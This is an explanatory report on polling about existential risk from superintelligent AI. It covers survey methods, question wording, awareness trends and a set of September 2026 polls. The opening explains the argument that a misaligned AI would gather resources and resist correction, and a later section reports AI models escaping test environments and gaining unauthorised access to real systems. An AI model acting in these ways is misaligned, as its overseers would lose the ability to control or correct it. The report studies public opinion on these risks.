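# Public opinion on the risk from superintelligent AI, and what short videos do to it

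## Superintelligence risk and how opinion about it is measured

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. AI researchers have argued for years about whether superintelligence poses such a risk. The general public began considering the question later, and campaigners now try to reach people with videos a minute or two long. Whether those videos change anyone's mind depends on what people believed beforehand, which is hard to find out.

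The argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous starts with how AI systems are made. Engineers train a very large network on examples and rewards instead of writing its goals directly, and nobody can reliably predict what it will pursue in a new situation. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and harder to reach after being switched off, so a capable system with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to gather resources and resist correction. If it could also plan, persuade and write software better than any human, people might be unable to stop it, and they would get no second attempt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this at length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A milder claim has wider support. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction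 from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Critics dispute different parts of the argument for superintelligence risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) includes the objection that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, may be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting what humans want because they learn from human writing. Other critics expect dangerous failures to appear first in weaker systems, where engineers can study and fix them. Some also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms already happening. Experts disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, puts it at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similarly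 severe disempowerment. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers than the rest.

### How polls work

How accurately a poll measures public opinion depends on how the pollster found its respondents. For a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, typically the US Postal Service's file of home addresses, and writes to them. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up, often through an advertisement that promised a reward. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three panels of each kind, with 29,937 American adults in all, against 28 benchmarks such as official vote counts. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. Among 18- to 29-year-olds, the opt-in error rose to 11.2 points,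 which is a problem for studies of TikTok's audience that use opt-in samples.

Much of that error comes from people who click through surveys for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, put trap questions to 11,114 opt-in respondents, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Such respondents lean towards "yes" whatever the question: 7% of the sample said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions. Dropping everyone who failed a trap question cut that share to 1%, though no method Mercer tried solved the problem completely. A yes/no question about whether AI might wipe out humanity will therefore get some meaningless yeses. Opt-in polls can still match probability polls on a broad question put to all adults, but they do worst on young people and on rare beliefs, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* with its head of methods,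 Courtney Kennedy.

Weighting corrects some of the mismatch between a sample and the country. If people without a degree make up 60% of adults but only 40% of the sample, the pollster counts each of their answers one and a half times. This works only for traits the pollster knows about. If people who worry about AI are more likely to finish a survey on AI, adjusting for age or education will not remove that bias.

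The margin of error covers only the error that comes from chance in who is sampled. The usual formula, which ABC News gives in its polling standards, is 1.96 × √(0.25 / n), where n is the number of respondents, 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.25 corresponds to an even split, which gives the widest margin. For the survey of 1,031 adults in Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the formula gives 3.05 percentage points. Weighting makes some answers count more than others, which reduces precision, and the survey firm estimated this "design effect" at 1.34. Multiplying 3.05 by the square root of 1.34 gives the published margin of 3.5 points. If the survey result is 50%, the true figure probably lies between 46.5% and 53.5%.

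Two polls of that size can differ by almost 5 points through chance alone, so a rise in concern from 50% to 54% may not be a real change. The margin of error is larger for small groups. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for all 5,511 respondents and 8.5 points for the 230 Asian adults among them. The formula assumes random selection and doesn't account for errors from an opt-in panel or a loaded question.

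### What the wording does

Question wording can shift a result by far more than the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports that in January 2003, 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Offering a list of answers can also change results. After the 2008 election, 58% chose the economy from a list as the issue that decided their vote, while only 35% of those who answered in their own words named it. Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones, and some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. That tendency could inflate agreement with the 2023 statement on AI extinction, which pollsters have reused as an agree/disagree item.

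Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers because he thought that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat. His objection also has some force for surveys of lay people, who may never have considered the possibility until a pollster raised it.

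The answer scale can matter even more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies long-range prediction, asked members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. In a follow-up, participants filled in the X in "1-in-X" after seeing examples such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. An institute employee, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said the size of the effect surprised the team. Neither number reliably shows what people believe, because people tend to pick numbers between 1 and 99 when asked for a percentage, and tiny ones after seeing a list of rare events. Figures like these are safer for comparing people who answered on the same scale than for learning how likely the public thinks extinction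 is.

### Four things a survey can measure

Suppose a pollster interviews Carol, an invented respondent who drives a school bus in Ohio and has seen a few alarming clips about AI.

The pollster first asks Carol to write down three things that could cause human extinction, and she lists nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change. Unprompted awareness is the share of people who name AI in response to such a question, and Carol is not among them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that open questions tend to capture the threats people think of first and keep respondents from ticking a risk they had never heard of. But typing an answer takes more time and effort than clicking one, and Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* confirms that people skip open questions more often.

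The pollster next asks Carol how concerned she is that AI could threaten human survival, and she says "somewhat." Prompted concern is the share of people who say they are worried after a question names the AI threat. Carol counts toward that share, as most Americans did in September 2026. The pollster then asks for a stated probability, which is her own estimate of the chance that it happens, and she says 3%. That is consistent with being somewhat concerned, since people insure their houses against fires they think are less likely than that.

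Finally, she ranks ten issues by how much they will affect her vote. Prices and health care come first, and AI comes ninth. This ranking measures salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things a person cares about or votes on. Carol's answers support both a campaigner who describes her as a worried citizen and a sceptic who says she cares more about other issues.

Real data show a similar divergence between perceived likelihood and perceived risk. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) had 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rate scenarios about AI's future, few of which resembled extinction. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely and less risky than the public did.

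### How to tell whether a message worked

The cheapest way to test a message is a pre/post design, in which researchers ask the same people the same question before and after exposure, with no comparison group. This can show that answers changed but not why. News may have broken in between, or participants may have shifted their answers because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find, which is called a demand effect. Kestin and Soares used this design on the audience of a talk about AI and extinction, and concede that attendees may have felt "social pressure" to report higher risk afterwards. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but do not remove it.

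In a randomized experiment, researchers assign people by chance to see a message or not. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so researchers can attribute a later difference larger than sampling error to the message. Randomization doesn't remove demand effects, because only the group that sees the message can guess its purpose. Showing the other group a video on an unrelated subject helps reduce these effects, as does asking again weeks later. Attention is another limitation, because participants who are paid to watch a clip usually watch it, while people scrolling on their phones may not.

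A short-form video is a clip of up to about three minutes made for feeds such as TikTok, YouTube Shorts and Instagram Reels, where software chooses the next video. A long-form video lasts roughly five minutes or more, and the viewer has usually chosen it. People who choose a half-hour documentary on AI are likely to be interested already, so a change in their opinions is weak evidence of how a one-minute clip affects people who come across it in a feed.

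### The 2019 baseline

*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a report by the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, provides an early and unusually detailed measurement of American opinion. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 American adults for it in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. YouGov matched them down to a sample of 2,000 on gender, age, race and education, then weighted that sample (Center for the Governance of AI, *Appendix A*).

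Each respondent considered five global risks from a list of 15. The survey text in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* defines a global risk as something that could have a significant negative impact on at least a tenth of the world's population. Respondents estimated the chance of each risk within ten years and rated its impact from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). The AI item, which 573 people answered, was broad and covered intended or unintended consequences that cause "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment".

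AI came out near the bottom. These are selected averages from Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*:

| Risk | Likelihood within ten years | Impact (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 45% | 2.33 |
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology for last place on likelihood, and only failure to address climate change, at 2.25, scored lower on impact. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Zhang and Dafoe point out that the answers, taken literally, imply that about eight of the 15 calamities would strike within a decade. They suspect that people tended to pick answers near the middle of the scale.

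Another part of the same survey supports that suspicion. It asked about a "critical AI systems failure", described as accidents that could kill a tenth of humanity or more. On average, respondents gave this a 58% chance of affecting large numbers of people worldwide within ten years. That is higher than the 45% for harmful consequences of AI in general, even though those would surely include mass death. The two questions were worded differently and went to different subsets of people, but it is hard to believe that either number reflects a considered forecast.

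Zhang and Dafoe suggest two explanations for AI's low rank. Americans may not have seen AI as a serious global danger, or they may have expected the danger to come more than ten years later. To support the second explanation, they cite a question about the long-run effect on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks (a lower bar than superintelligence). Of the respondents, 12% chose "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", another 22% chose "on balance bad", and 26% expected a good effect. The 12% is a loose upper limit on the share who expected extinction, because people who expected a very bad outcome short of extinction could also choose that answer.

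The survey also included a small randomized experiment with written text. All respondents read that an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning, and three of the four groups read a further passage. One passage warned of catastrophic accidents and ended with a quotation from Elon Musk about a third world war. Of the group that read it, 46% agreed that the US should invest more in military AI and 20% disagreed, compared with 49% and 14% of the group that read nothing more. Another passage gave the same warning about accidents but ended with Stephen Hawking's fear that AI could be "the worst event in the history of our civilization". It had no detectable effect. Since the two passages differed only in their closing quotations, the modest effect of the first looks fragile. That effect was also on views about military spending, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone had come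 to think extinction more likely.

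## Who names AI when asked what could end humanity

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated dangers from a list, so they didn't have to think of AI themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of such dangers, provides no list. Five times since December 2022, it has asked Americans to "list three events, in order of probability (from most to least probable)" that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years".

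Anyone who names AI among their three answers counts as aware, whether it comes first or last. "Robots" and "computers" also count, but "technology" doesn't. Respondents come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and must be adults who live in the US and speak fluent English.

### Five surveys since 2022

The share who named AI has risen in every wave. The last column shows how large a rise chance alone could easily produce, assuming 300 respondents per wave, the sample size the Observatory gives.

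| Wave | Named AI | Rise since the previous wave | Rise that chance could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 points | 4.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 points | 5.5 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 points | 6.3 points |
| After the summer of 2026 | 34% | 10 points | 7.2 points |

To get the margin of error for a single wave, replace the 0.25 in the usual formula with p(1 − p), where p is the share who named AI. With p at 0.34 and n at 300, the margin is 5.4 points, so the true figure among people like these is probably between 29% and 39%. A rise contains the sampling error of two waves, so its formula adds p(1 − p) / n for both waves under the square root. For the latest rise, from 24% to 34%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76 / 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 300), or 7.2 points.

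The two most recent rises are therefore larger than chance would easily produce, but the rise from 12% to 15% is not. The first rise, from 7% to 12%, is only just large enough. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* gives less rounded figures of 6.9% and 12.3%, which make that rise slightly larger, and a sample of 350 for April 2023. (It also calls the change "a growth of 178 percent", but the correct figure is 78%.) Sampling error can't account for the 27-point rise over the whole period.

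None of these surveys showed participants a video or an article about AI before asking the question. The first two waves were part of an experiment with news items, but the question came before the items. The series therefore measures people's existing views, and it can't separate the influence of short videos from that of newspapers, long videos or a chatbot at work. In 2023 the Observatory suggested that coverage of ChatGPT, which was weeks old at the time of the first wave, might explain the early rise. At least 80% of the participants in each group that April had heard of ChatGPT.

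The Observatory suggests two causes for the 2026 rise: faster progress in AI, and what it calls "the rogue AI summer", when misbehaving AI systems got a lot of press. It adds, "somewhat more speculatively", that awareness now seems to be growing faster than in the previous two years, perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's launch. The raw numbers fit this. Awareness grew by a little over a point a month in the winter of 2022–23, a quarter of a point a month over the next year, just under half a point a month until December 2025, and roughly a point a month since.

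However, each of those rates is calculated from only two small samples. If the share had risen steadily from 15% in April 2024 to 34% in the latest wave, it would have been about 28% in December 2025. The measured share was 24%, with a margin of error of 4.8 points, so the data are also compatible with a steady rise. The Observatory says it has too few data points to be sure.

Some of the latest rise may also fade. In January 2022, 43% of Britons picked nuclear war as a likely cause of human extinction, according to YouGov's *Nuclear fears rise among extinction worries*. Russia invaded Ukraine a month later, and the figure rose to 61%. By mid-2023 it had fallen to 55%. A survey that followed a summer of alarming AI stories may have been taken at a similar peak.

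### Are Prolific users like everyone else?

A commenter on Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* warned that Prolific's users are "quite liberal and quite educated" and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The commenter advised reweighting any Prolific sample before drawing conclusions about the public. The Observatory's posts on the 2025 and 2026 waves don't mention any weighting.

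The political skew probably doesn't inflate the results. In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. 14% of Kamala Harris's voters and 18% of Donald Trump's chose AI. At those rates, 15% of a sample with 74% Democratic voters would choose AI, compared with 16% of an evenly split sample. The gap between the two groups is small enough to be chance, but Rethink Priorities found a gap in the same direction in April 2023, when 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans called AI the single most likely cause.

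Age could matter more. In the YouGov survey, 21% of adults under 30 chose AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over, so a sample with too many young people would overstate awareness.

A bias that stays the same from wave to wave can't explain a rise from 7% to 34%. The rise could be an illusion only if the mix of people on Prolific had changed a great deal. It could also be real but ahead of the rest of the country, because people on Prolific react to AI news sooner. That seems plausible, since people who earn money from online tasks probably come across AI more often than most. Weighting by party or education wouldn't correct for this difference.

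Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, also used Prolific, but their sample was much larger and they weighted it by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024 they asked British adults to list the three things most likely to lead to human extinction in the next 100 years. They paid £0.30 for about two minutes' work and kept the subject hidden until people had entered the survey, so that people interested in extinction would not be more likely to join. Quality checks and the removal of Northern Ireland residents left 1,452 respondents. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and a human coder went through the results.

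An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI when asked what could end humanity. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events at 25%. Natural disasters, at 10%, were roughly level with AI.

Education made no clear difference to whether people named AI, which weakens the education half of the complaint about Prolific. Voters for Reform, a right-wing populist party, tended to name AI most often. Elsey and Moss had no firm explanation for this and suggested it could be an artefact of the method. Reform voters seldom mention climate change, which leaves one of their three answers free for something less obvious. The same could be true of Republicans, 12% of whom chose climate change in the 2025 YouGov survey, compared with 56% of Democrats.

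The British figure of 9% is well below the 15% that the Observatory found in the US about three months earlier, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Differences in country, weighting or question wording might explain it. Only the British survey reports weighting its results. British respondents were asked for the "most likely" causes of humanity's end, while the Observatory asked for events that "could potentially" end humanity.

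### What "aware" leaves out

Readers commenting on Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* pointed out that its coding rule counts people as unaware if they know the argument about AI but think three other things are more likely to kill everyone. They added that a place in the top three reveals little about how likely a person thinks the event is, since someone who puts the total risk of extinction at one in a million still has a top three.

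The reply accepted both points but said they probably didn't change the results much. It argued that most people find human extinction almost absurd, so very few would have three other serious extinction worries to name instead of AI.

Elsey and Moss's data make that hard to accept. Of their 1,452 respondents, 1,302 (about 90%) gave exactly three usable causes. Whether or not these were serious worries, they filled the available places, so respondents could leave AI out in favour of climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The Observatory's figure is therefore better read as the share of people who think of AI among the first three dangers. The share who have heard that AI might cause extinction must be higher, but the series can't show by how much.

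The Observatory calls its method rough because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves, and it says the percentage who name AI isn't very meaningful on its own. It still prefers the open question to asking for a probability, because when it asked for one, many people gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an extinction risk at all. The two methods usually showed similar trends.

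### Lists and single choices

When a survey lists possible threats, respondents only have to recognise AI as one rather than think of it themselves. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase…* (2023), Britons could choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 17% chose "robots/artificial intelligence", up from 5% in 2016 and 7% in early 2022. Nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change at 38% and pandemics at 29%. Elsey and Moss found a very similar ranking a year later without a list, but the percentages differed. AI's share was about twice as high with the list, while climate change's was 20 points lower.

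Elsey and Moss attribute some of this to the number of answers people gave. Nearly all their respondents named three causes, whereas YouGov's seem to have picked about two each, which lowers every figure in YouGov's list. AI's figure was still higher there, so something about the list must have raised it in particular. Elsey and Moss guess that people may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until they see it listed, and then find it plausible. Or people may have already thought of it but been afraid of looking silly if they said so, until a pollster's list made it a respectable answer.

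The Rethink Priorities poll of April 2023 bears somewhat on the second guess. It found that 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, while respondents guessed on average that 18% of the population held that view. People who hide an embarrassing belief may still attribute it to others, so the gap could reflect self-censorship. It could equally mean that people are bad at guessing what strangers think, and Rethink Priorities couldn't tell which.

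In the United States, by contrast, a larger share of people named AI in answer to an open question than picked it from a list. In August 2025, 16% of YouGov's respondents picked AI from a list, and four months later 24% of the Observatory's respondents named it without one. The number of answers again explains part of the gap, since YouGov's respondents picked about two threats each and the Observatory asks for three. YouGov's question also sets no time limit, so people could choose threats that might be a million years away, such as a meteor. Awareness of AI may also have grown in those four months. But a list should remind people of AI, so the higher figure from the open question is surprising. The most likely explanation is that Prolific users name AI more readily than the public does, which would make both the 24% and the later 34% somewhat too high for the country as a whole.

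AI gets its lowest figures when people can choose only one threat. When Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 Americans on Prolific for the single most likely cause of extinction and adjusted the answers to match the population, 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear war. AI came last of the five specific threats, behind pandemics at 8%. That same month, 12% of the Observatory's respondents named AI in answer to the open question. Both results can be right, because a single choice doesn't count people who consider AI the second or third most likely cause. A 4% result is also close to the level of noise in such polls, since 3% of Americans chose a zombie apocalypse from YouGov's 2025 list.

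Carol, the invented bus driver who listed nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change, would count differently in each of these polls. The Observatory would code her as unaware. If YouGov showed her its list, she might notice "robots / artificial intelligence", remember the clips she has seen, and tick it in place of climate change, which would put her among the 16%. If she could pick only one threat, she would pick nuclear war, so the poll would not count her as naming AI.

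Rating questions don't make respondents choose among threats, so people can say that they worry about AI as well as everything else. None of these formats allows that. In spring 2023 YouGov had Americans rate nine possible causes of extinction one at a time, and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. That is more than ten times the share that chose AI as the most likely cause in the Rethink Priorities poll. But ratings also make it easy to express concern, and one American in ten was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes, including an alien invasion.

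## The polls of September 2026 on AI and human survival

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *'Gambling with our lives'*, Associated Press story, 2026). In another post, he said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

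Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. CBS News reported his estimate under the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, as Nolan (2026) noted in the Fortune report *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. This time, important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning.

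By the next day the resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The Associated Press said the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but that figure is probably too high because one person can view a post several times. X also has users worldwide, but the polls that followed questioned only Americans.

People had other reasons to worry that month. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Soon after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to slow down together. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed the call. President Trump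 dismissed the warnings about extinction. A mid-September poll can't separate the effect of Coxon's posts from the effects of these other events. It also can't show the effect of short videos, because Coxon and Hubinger wrote their warnings as text and the polls didn't show anyone a clip.

### Five questions side by side

Politico's poll came first. The London firm Public First ran it online from 13 to 15 September with 2,064 American adults, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News published its poll on 18 September in *Will AI harm humans?*, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September. Two older YouGov polls serve as comparisons. YouGov ran one for Yahoo in October 2025, according to Android Central, and asked 1,989 adults a similar question in November 2023 (YouGov,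 2023).

| Poll | Date | What people rated | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 20 November 2023 | Concern that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very, 25% somewhat, 24% not very, 23% not at all, 11% unsure |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Likelihood that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | Size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
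| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026 | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worried |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September 2026 | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned. The total for the Politico poll depends on which answers are counted. The top three answers come to 63%, which the Express Tribune rounds up to "about two-thirds". Adding the 15% who called the risk small gives 78% who see some risk. Landymore groups the lower answers differently and counts 22% who saw a very small risk or none. The 63% is more useful than the 78%, because someone who thinks AI poses a small risk of destroying humanity may not be worried.

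Some headlines overstated the poll results. Landymore's described most Americans as "terrified", although Public First had asked them how big a risk was, not how they felt about it. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) replaces Quinnipiac's "concerned" with "fear", though nearly half of the people it counts were only "somewhat" concerned.

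The published margins of error are not quite comparable either. Public First's margin of 2.2 points is what the usual formula gives for 2,064 people before any allowance for weighting. Quinnipiac appears to include such an allowance. Its March 2026 poll on AI reached 1,397 adults through random dialling and had a margin of 3.3 points, according to eMarketer's *US Consumers Are Generally Concerned and Not Very Excited About AI* (2026), while the formula alone would give 2.6.

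### What the wording explains

Carol, the invented bus driver, was "somewhat" concerned and put the chance of AI ending humanity at 3%. The three polls would classify her differently even if her opinion stayed the same. Quinnipiac would count her among its 73%. In the Politico poll she would probably choose a small risk, which would keep her out of the 63%. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll she would be among the people who thought the destruction of humanity unlikely.

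Someone far more alarmed than Carol could also give the same answer to the Yahoo/YouGov question as an unworried person. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 11%, just above Hubinger's lower limit, could reasonably call that a significant risk and still say that extinction isn't likely.

People can be concerned about a terrible outcome even if they think the chance of it is slim. They have to think the chance is higher to see a moderate risk, and higher still to call the outcome likely. The results follow that order, with 73% concerned, 63% seeing a moderate risk and 53% calling the outcome likely. Wording alone could produce this pattern even if nobody had changed their mind between October 2025 and September 2026. Yahoo/YouGov's 53% and Quinnipiac's 73% don't establish a 20-point rise, because the two polls asked different questions.

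The questions also describe different outcomes. Humanity could survive something that "threatens" its survival, and "could potentially" weakens the claim further. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean the ruin of civilisation, while "the end of the human race on Earth" is hard to read as anything but extinction. The CBS News question includes the least severe outcomes, because an AI agent that emptied someone's bank account would have harmed people without threatening the species. Its result shows that most Americans take the idea of AI acting on its own seriously, but it is weak evidence of what they think about extinction.

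Naming AI as the cause can raise the share of people who say they are concerned about human extinction. In 2023, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, while 46% were concerned about AI causing it. These results are inconsistent, since anyone who worries that AI will end humanity must also worry that humanity will end. The three-point gap could be chance, but several other causes also drew more concern than extinction in general. YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a specific story more believable than the general statement that includes it.

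A YouGov survey from March 2026 fits the same pattern. When asked about "a technology" causing the end of the human race, 41% of respondents were concerned and 45% were not. When YouGov named AI later in the year, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives said they were concerned, even though the broader question should draw at least as much concern, since AI is a technology. Opinion may have moved between the two surveys, but people probably also find it easier to worry about AI than about an unnamed technology.

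In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a forum discussion of YouGov's 2023 results, one commenter accepted that YouGov is a reputable pollster but thought the phrase "How concerned, if at all, are you" probably biased the answers. The phrase suggests that concern is the normal response, although "if at all" lets people say they aren't concerned. Quinnipiac's question also asks about concern, so the same criticism probably applies to its 73% figure.

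The Yahoo/YouGov poll has a different weakness. It presented a series of predictions and asked how likely each was. 53% of respondents thought AI would probably destroy humanity, and 60% thought it would probably become advanced enough to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change. The shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% called both predictions likely. Many people probably judged each prediction separately without combining them into one view of the future, although both could come true if an AI cured cancer and later killed everyone.

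A third prediction in that poll was that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 63% thought it likely. Permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe. At least a tenth of respondents thought humans would probably lose control of AI but did not expect it to destroy humanity.

### Did September change minds?

A clean test would ask similar groups of people the same extinction question shortly before and shortly after 8 September, but none of the polls above does that. On a related subject, Quinnipiac asked in identical words in March and September 2026 whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share answering "more harm" was 55% in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and 53% in September.

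The measured share of Americans who expect AI to harm their daily lives fell by 2 points between March and September. If the September poll was about as precise as the March one, the margin of error on that change is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or 4.7 points, so the true change probably lies between a fall of 6.7 points and a rise of 2.7. A large rise over that period is therefore unlikely. The share had risen by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

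Fear of extinction could still have grown without changing the answers to the Quinnipiac question. Carol, for example, might have read Hubinger's post and decided that AI could kill her grandchildren, but kept using it to plan her bus routes.

By contrast, YouGov found concern about AI rising quickly when it polled Americans for The Economist from 18 to 21 September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). This is compatible with Quinnipiac's finding, since people can come to see AI as a more serious risk to the world without expecting more trouble in their own lives. The rise may be a response to alarming news that month, but it may also have begun in the spring.

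There are signs of such an earlier rise. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who say they are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, before Coxon resigned. Unprompted awareness, as measured by the Existential Risk Observatory, had already risen from 15% in April 2024 to 24% in December 2025. But the share of Americans who described themselves as "cautious" about advances in AI barely changed. It was 53% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and 54% in a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adults conducted from 31 March to 2 April 2026.

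Concern about extinction has also fallen before. YouGov measured it at 46% in spring 2023 and 43% that November. MarketingProfs reports that it was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults around the start of December 2024, which used almost the same wording. Chance could easily produce a difference of 3.6 points between samples of that size, but the drop after November 2023 was 7 points, so it was probably real if the two surveys reached similar kinds of people. ChatGPT was new in early 2023 and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared that May, so the higher figures may reflect a burst of attention that then faded. The concern measured in September 2026 could fade too.

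The September warnings could only have moved people who believed they were sincere. About half of those in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity mean what they say, while 26% thought such warnings were marketing. A Quinnipiac University poll found that only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, but the two results don't conflict, because a warning about one's own product is easier to believe than a promise about it.

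Polls published in October asked about related subjects. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said so in an AP-NORC poll. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. A person could hold both views because of worries about jobs or electricity bills, so neither result shows whether fear of extinction lasted beyond September. The September polls also asked about slowing or pausing AI, but supporting a policy is different from believing in the danger.

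In November 2026, Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. Because all five agree, one pollster's wording is unlikely to explain the result. But the result concerns AI in general, so it doesn't show how many people fear for human survival.

### Who worries

The clearest change since 2023 is that liberals have become more concerned than conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%.

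The 19-point change among liberals is unlikely to be chance. Even if each survey had included only 300 liberals, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 300 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 300), or 7.9 points. The 3-point lead that conservatives had in 2023 could easily be noise, and the two sides were probably level then. The issue seems to have polarised since, as the title of that 2023 forum discussion suggested it still could.

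The September polls found a partisan gap in the same direction, though its size depended on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The Economist/YouGov poll asked how serious the risks of AI are and found a much wider gap. According to YouGov, 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. But Landymore notes that Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to say it was "almost certain" that AI would wipe out humanity.

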